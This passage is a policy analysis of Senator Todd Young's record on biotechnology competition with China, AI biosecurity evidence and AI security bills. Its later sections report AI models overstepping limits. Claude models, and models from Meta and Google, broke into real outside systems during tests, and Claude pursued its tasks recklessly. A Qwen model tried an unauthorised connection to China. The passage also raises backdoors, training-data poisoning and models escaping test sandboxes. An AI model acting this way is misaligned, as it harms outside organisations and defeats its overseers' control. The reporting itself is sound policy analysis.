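Young has been inconsistent about how China compares with the United States in biotechnology. He told the House subcommittee that "China has caught up". A few months later he told Galvin that China was still second in research but could overtake the United States if current trends continued. The final report says that the United States is falling behind in "key areas", and its figures support this more cautious wording.

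In synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with new functions, researchers in the United States published 45% of the most highly cited papers in 2010 and researchers in China published 13%. By 2023, the US share had fallen to 7% and China's had risen to 60%. In drug development, Chinese companies' share of new clinical trials rose from 3% in 2013 to 28% in 2023. In December 2025, the commission wrote that China was surpassing the United States in "certain domains of biopharmaceutical innovation", according to the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Healthcare in the FY25 NDAA* (2026).

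But the United States still has more biotechnology companies, patents and Nobel laureates than any other country, and its biotechnology firms are worth more in total. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country. China has clearly gained very quickly and leads in some fields, which is a good reason to worry about the trend but does not establish that China leads overall.

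The case is weaker for AI-biology convergence, the part Young stresses. The commission cites BioMap, a Chinese firm whose biological model has more than 100 billion parameters, but a model's size is weak evidence of how well it works. Young also told the subcommittee that China had that year created "the first fully AI-generated prescription drug". He apparently meant a lung-scarring treatment from Insilico Medicine, which has research facilities in Hong Kong. Doctors could not prescribe it then and still cannot. In September 2026, Insilico dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before a company normally seeks approval, as it reported in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*.

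### The evidence on AI and biological weapons

The commission also worries that AI will help people make biological weapons. The best direct evidence on beginners is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI chatbots from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but chance could explain that too. Because so few participants finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

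Developers have been more worried about later models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds, which covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

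The trial and the ratings are consistent with each other. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved in a laboratory with help from models that are now more than a year old. A developer's rating is a judgement about what a model might make possible, and a careful company will add safeguards before it has proof of harm. AI probably helps more now than it did in mid-2025, but the ratings do not measure how much more a beginner could achieve in a laboratory.

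Both kinds of evidence also concern general-purpose models, whereas the commission's data would mainly improve specialised biological ones. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats the two types of model as separate problems and the governance of biological data as a third. The commission's plans therefore face the awkward objection that better data could make biological models more useful to people who want to cause harm, and that faster regulation could leave officials less time to notice.

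The commission replies that the Web of Biological Data would have access controls from the start, with stricter controls for more sensitive data, and that the quicker route to market is for familiar products. It also argues that slow, scattered rules are themselves dangerous. When oversight falls behind, scientists and governments resort to moratoriums, which cause delays and reduce public trust. A single expert body could update the rules continuously and help researchers follow them.

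This answers the objection about regulation better than the one about data. The commission defines sensitive biological data as data that could identify a person or group. Its examples of data that need protection are mostly medical records, human genomes and commercial secrets, and it notes that most data on microbes is already open. These controls would protect patients and companies, and might keep some data from China. But they might not restrict the dangerous-pathogen data that matters most for misuse unless the laboratory running the system added a rule for it.

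Without such a rule, much would depend on screening DNA orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes controls on DNA synthesis and exports as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but says the government lacks the capacity to enforce them as the technical barriers fall. Congress could pass the data bills without the biosecurity bill, but it would be safer to pass them together.

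## How does Young propose to deal with the risks of AI?

At the a16z summit in 2024, Martin Casado asked Young for his "P doom", the probability that humanity suffers a catastrophe. Young answered "low, but not non-existent". According to a16z's transcript, he said the country needed to hedge against such unlikely but very damaging events. He wanted to first study them much better, before taking "more costly action" that might deprive humanity of some of AI's benefits. He expected some "unsteadiness" in the short run, while people learned how AI systems work and developed countermeasures, but thought AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe in the long run.

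Studying the risks first makes sense if the dangers appear gradually and people can correct their early mistakes, but less sense if models improve faster than researchers can test them or the first serious accident is irreversible. Even a 1% chance of a large enough disaster can justify expensive precautions. Young did not say what evidence would persuade him to accept costly limits, so it is hard to tell when the studying would end.

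### Laws that do not single out AI

Young prefers laws that prohibit harmful conduct whatever tool a person uses. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether the fraudster uses a telephone or a cloned voice. He told Casado that rules should typically be "technology-agnostic", with exceptions only in "rare instances where there's a compelling argument". He also suspected that some colleagues wanted to use AI as an excuse to pass bills they had "prepared two decades ago". But he said the United States should develop standards with its allies for "platform technologies", including AI and synthetic biology, so that the Chinese Communist Party does not set them instead.

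This approach works best when someone misuses AI on purpose, because existing law can hold that person responsible. It is harder to apply when a model causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. A victim could sue for negligence, but the court would need to know what a careful developer does, and the industry has few agreed standards. Young's approach therefore also needs good technical standards.

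It also needs officials who understand AI. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Young supported the decision because he thought government had grown out of touch with his constituents. But he conceded to ChinaTalk that officials might now adapt too slowly to technologies like AI. Congress would have to write more detailed laws and revise them more often. He wanted every agency to have technical experts who could tell Congress where the law had gaps, and more flexible pay and hiring rules to attract them. He agreed that the office running the chip subsidies, which hired under its own rules, might be a model. He also thought Congress had been wrong to abolish its Office of Technology Assessment.

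He said of Congress, "It's our time to put up or shut up." Two years later, Congress had done little of this. In September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections concerned AI's effect on consumers' electricity costs.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Young's main bill on AI testing is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which he wrote with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state. They introduced it in April 2024 to establish the AI Safety Institute in law. The Biden administration had set up the institute inside NIST without an act of Congress, so a later administration could change or close it.

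In July 2024 Young made light of a Republican platform promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and predicted "mostly continuity and evolution" between administrations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The institute survived, but in 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) describes the change as reflecting the administration's move from AI safety towards rapid growth.

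Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on 26 February 2026 with the new name in it. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) differs in several ways from the first version, whose text is in AGORA's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024).

| Provision | 2024 bill, as introduced | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Body | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
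| Deadline for setting it up | One year | 90 days |
| Aim of its guidelines | "Safe development, deployment, and use" | "Secure development, deployment, and use" |
| Red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) | Adversarial testing to find flaws, such as harmful outputs and unforeseen behaviour | Adversarial testing, with no list of flaws to look for |
| Incidents | Tools to help agencies track harm caused by AI systems | A toolkit for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems |
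| Foreign governments | No gifts from them | No access for organisations under the control or influence of certain governments |
| Enforcement | No new powers | No new powers |

The 2024 list of functions also included research on explaining how models work, and guidelines to stop AI systems from violating privacy and other rights. Both are missing from the 2026 list, which would instead give CAISI several economic tasks, such as identifying occupations that need AI training and examining weak points in the chip supply. CAISI would still support red-teaming and examine safeguards against using AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

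The Trump administration is probably not responsible for every change. The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the bill in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) shows that some of the present structure dates from then. But the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) presents the new version as a response to the administration, saying that it reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding".

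The centre's powers would hardly change. In both versions it would work with public information and whatever companies chose to provide, and it could not punish anyone for ignoring its advice. The 2026 bill adds protection for companies that cooperate by letting them mark their material as confidential. That material would be exempt from public records requests, and only the company and CAISI could see it. This should encourage companies to share more. But read literally, the bill would also stop CAISI from passing a company's confidential evidence of a dangerous capability to another agency, except in a combined form that did not identify the company.

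There are practical reasons to keep the standards voluntary. NIST is a measurement agency with little experience of policing companies, and developers would probably tell it less if it could fine them. The Senate also usually needs 60 votes to pass a bill, which means support from both parties. Voluntary standards can gain force later if customers write them into contracts, courts use them to judge negligence or Congress makes them compulsory, but until then the least careful developers can ignore them.

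Even this modest bill has not passed. The Commerce Committee approved it in 2024, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence law, but they failed after a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz, objected. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists the last action on 18 December, and the bill lapsed about two weeks later. Cruz now chairs the Commerce Committee, which must consider the new version first. The bill tracker PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) still lists that version as introduced, and it too will lapse if it hasn't passed when the session ends. The House Science Committee has moved faster on a separate bill to create an AI centre, which it advanced on 25 June, a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

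### Theft, sabotage and Chinese models

Young's other AI security bill addresses threats from foreign governments. A trained model is largely a file of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it. An intruder might also tamper with the training data so that the model misbehaves later. Young wrote the bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, with Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat who sits with him on the Intelligence Committee. It would direct the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects government systems, to write an "AI Security Playbook". The playbook would identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI systems and set out security strategies and contingency plans, according to *Young, Kelly Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Young's office.

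To prepare the playbook, NSA staff would, under the bill's text, review developers' published safety frameworks, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit the places where companies build AI. FedScoop reports that the agency would also work with national laboratories that have expertise in AI security. The playbook could be useful because a private company cannot easily judge what a foreign intelligence service can do. But it would be guidance, so its value would depend on whether developers followed it.

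With Honor, a veterans' group that endorsed the bill, lists it as S. 3202 and H.R. 3919. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it as a separate bill. Congress more often passes such measures as part of the annual defence and intelligence acts.

In 2025 Young also wrote to Lutnick about DeepSeek, together with Ted Budd of North Carolina and five other Republican senators. They asked the Commerce Department to investigate claims by US officials that DeepSeek supported China's military and shared user information with Chinese surveillance agencies. They also asked it to check Chinese open models for backdoors, review how AI models might get around export controls on chips, and explain how CAISI would work on cybersecurity and data protection. The senators compared the danger with that of Huawei equipment, which Congress had paid to remove from American telephone networks (Office of Senator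 Todd Young, *Young, Budd Urge Commerce Department to Probe DeepSeek AI’s Connections to China*).

The comparison works better for some uses than others. Someone who types into DeepSeek's own app sends data to the company. A business can instead download an open model, run it on its own computers and block outside connections. The main worry is then hidden behaviour in the model, which testers may struggle to find. In a later letter to the administration, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators cited a test in which a model from another Chinese family, Qwen, tried to connect to a server in China without permission. They acknowledged that this did not establish deliberate malice.

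### State laws

Young wants a federal AI standard that would limit what states can do on their own (pre-emption). In January 2026 he said he favoured one but "may have to accommodate narrow areas of state concern", such as laws against deepfakes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard* (2026). He argued that investors need predictable rules to judge whether a project is likely to earn enough, and warned that without them "the investment will stop".

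That prediction looks too strong, since companies have kept investing heavily while states have passed their own laws. The argument is also about certainty, so it does not favour weak rules over strict ones, because a strict federal law would be just as predictable if Congress did not change it.

His voting record adds little evidence of his views. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Young voted for the removal, but so did Cruz, who had proposed the moratorium.

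Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that the Future of AI Innovation Act could displace state laws by implication, because CAISI's help would let federal agencies "occupy the entire field" of AI regulation. This argument seems weak. Jung adds the word "regulatory" to a phrase about agencies' "missions", and the passage only has CAISI help agencies carry out their own evaluations. Courts would probably require much more federal regulation than voluntary standards before finding that it left no room for the states.

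Together, Young's two positions could leave developers with fewer binding duties than before, if Congress overrode state safety laws and replaced them with only voluntary standards. He gives a law on deepfakes as an example of what states could still pass, but this doesn't suggest that he would also allow state laws on the safety of frontier AI.

### The letter to the National Security Council

On 24 September 2026 Young wrote to Marco Rubio, who is secretary of state and national security adviser. He warned that AI-enabled attacks could target hospitals, electric grids and other infrastructure (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). He asked the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, to hold formal talks with AI developers and cybersecurity experts. In his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, he called for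 "recurring discussions".

The letter followed several incidents that summer. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems four times during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

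Rubio does not appear to have answered Young's letter publicly. Before a White House summit on AI guardrails, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents in critical infrastructure, according to *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 4 October Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A summit and signed commitments usually take more than five days to arrange, so the letter is unlikely to have caused either.

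Young's request was still relevant in mid-November, despite the task force. On November 17, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, who worked with Young on the roadmap, asked Clayton to bring together developers, cybersecurity companies and infrastructure operators. Their request was more specific than Young's. They wanted NIST to develop standards for defensive AI tools, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help hospitals, banks and utilities adopt them.

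### The dispute over voluntary standards

Some groups want Congress to go much further than Young does. Eight days before Young wrote to Rubio, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. They wrote that a voluntary system reaches only as far as companies allow. They did not mention Young's bills, but this argument applies to those bills too.

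The summer's incidents also show a gap in Young's emphasis on adversaries. Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. No foreign government had stolen Claude or told it to attack anyone, so a playbook against spies would do little about such behavior. The 2024 version of the Future of AI Innovation Act came closer to addressing it, because it directed testers to look for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". The 2026 version would still allow CAISI to look for them but would no longer direct it to.

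Supporters reply that voluntary standards help companies build safer products without slowing them down. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, in a statement released by Young's office, praised the 2026 bill for combining research and public data with "voluntary standards and safety mechanisms". This argument has some merit even for accidents, because a good standard for isolating test systems might have prevented the Claude incidents, and Anthropic had good reason to follow one.

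The other argument for voluntary standards, that they can pass a divided Senate, has less evidence to support it. Mandatory standards would probably face more opposition, but Young and Cantwell's bill has not reached a vote of the full Senate, despite having sponsors from both parties in two successive Congresses.

Two of Young's closest partners have since moved closer to the critics' position. In October, Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They also wanted agencies to check whether models can escape the closed environments where developers test them.

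Young's September letter is best understood as a new application of his old view. In 2024 he said that the first step was to understand the dangers, and in 2026 he asked the government to meet the people who understand them best. His tone had changed. He had once warned investors about "fantastical doomsday scenarios", and now he was pressing his own party's White House about attacks on hospitals. But he asked for talks, not new rules for developers. His honorary role in the Atlantic Council's 2026 AI commission does not show a change in his view either, because it does not make him responsible for everything in the think tank's report. Support for compulsory testing would be a real change, and he could begin by adding a testing requirement to the bill he wrote with Cantwell.
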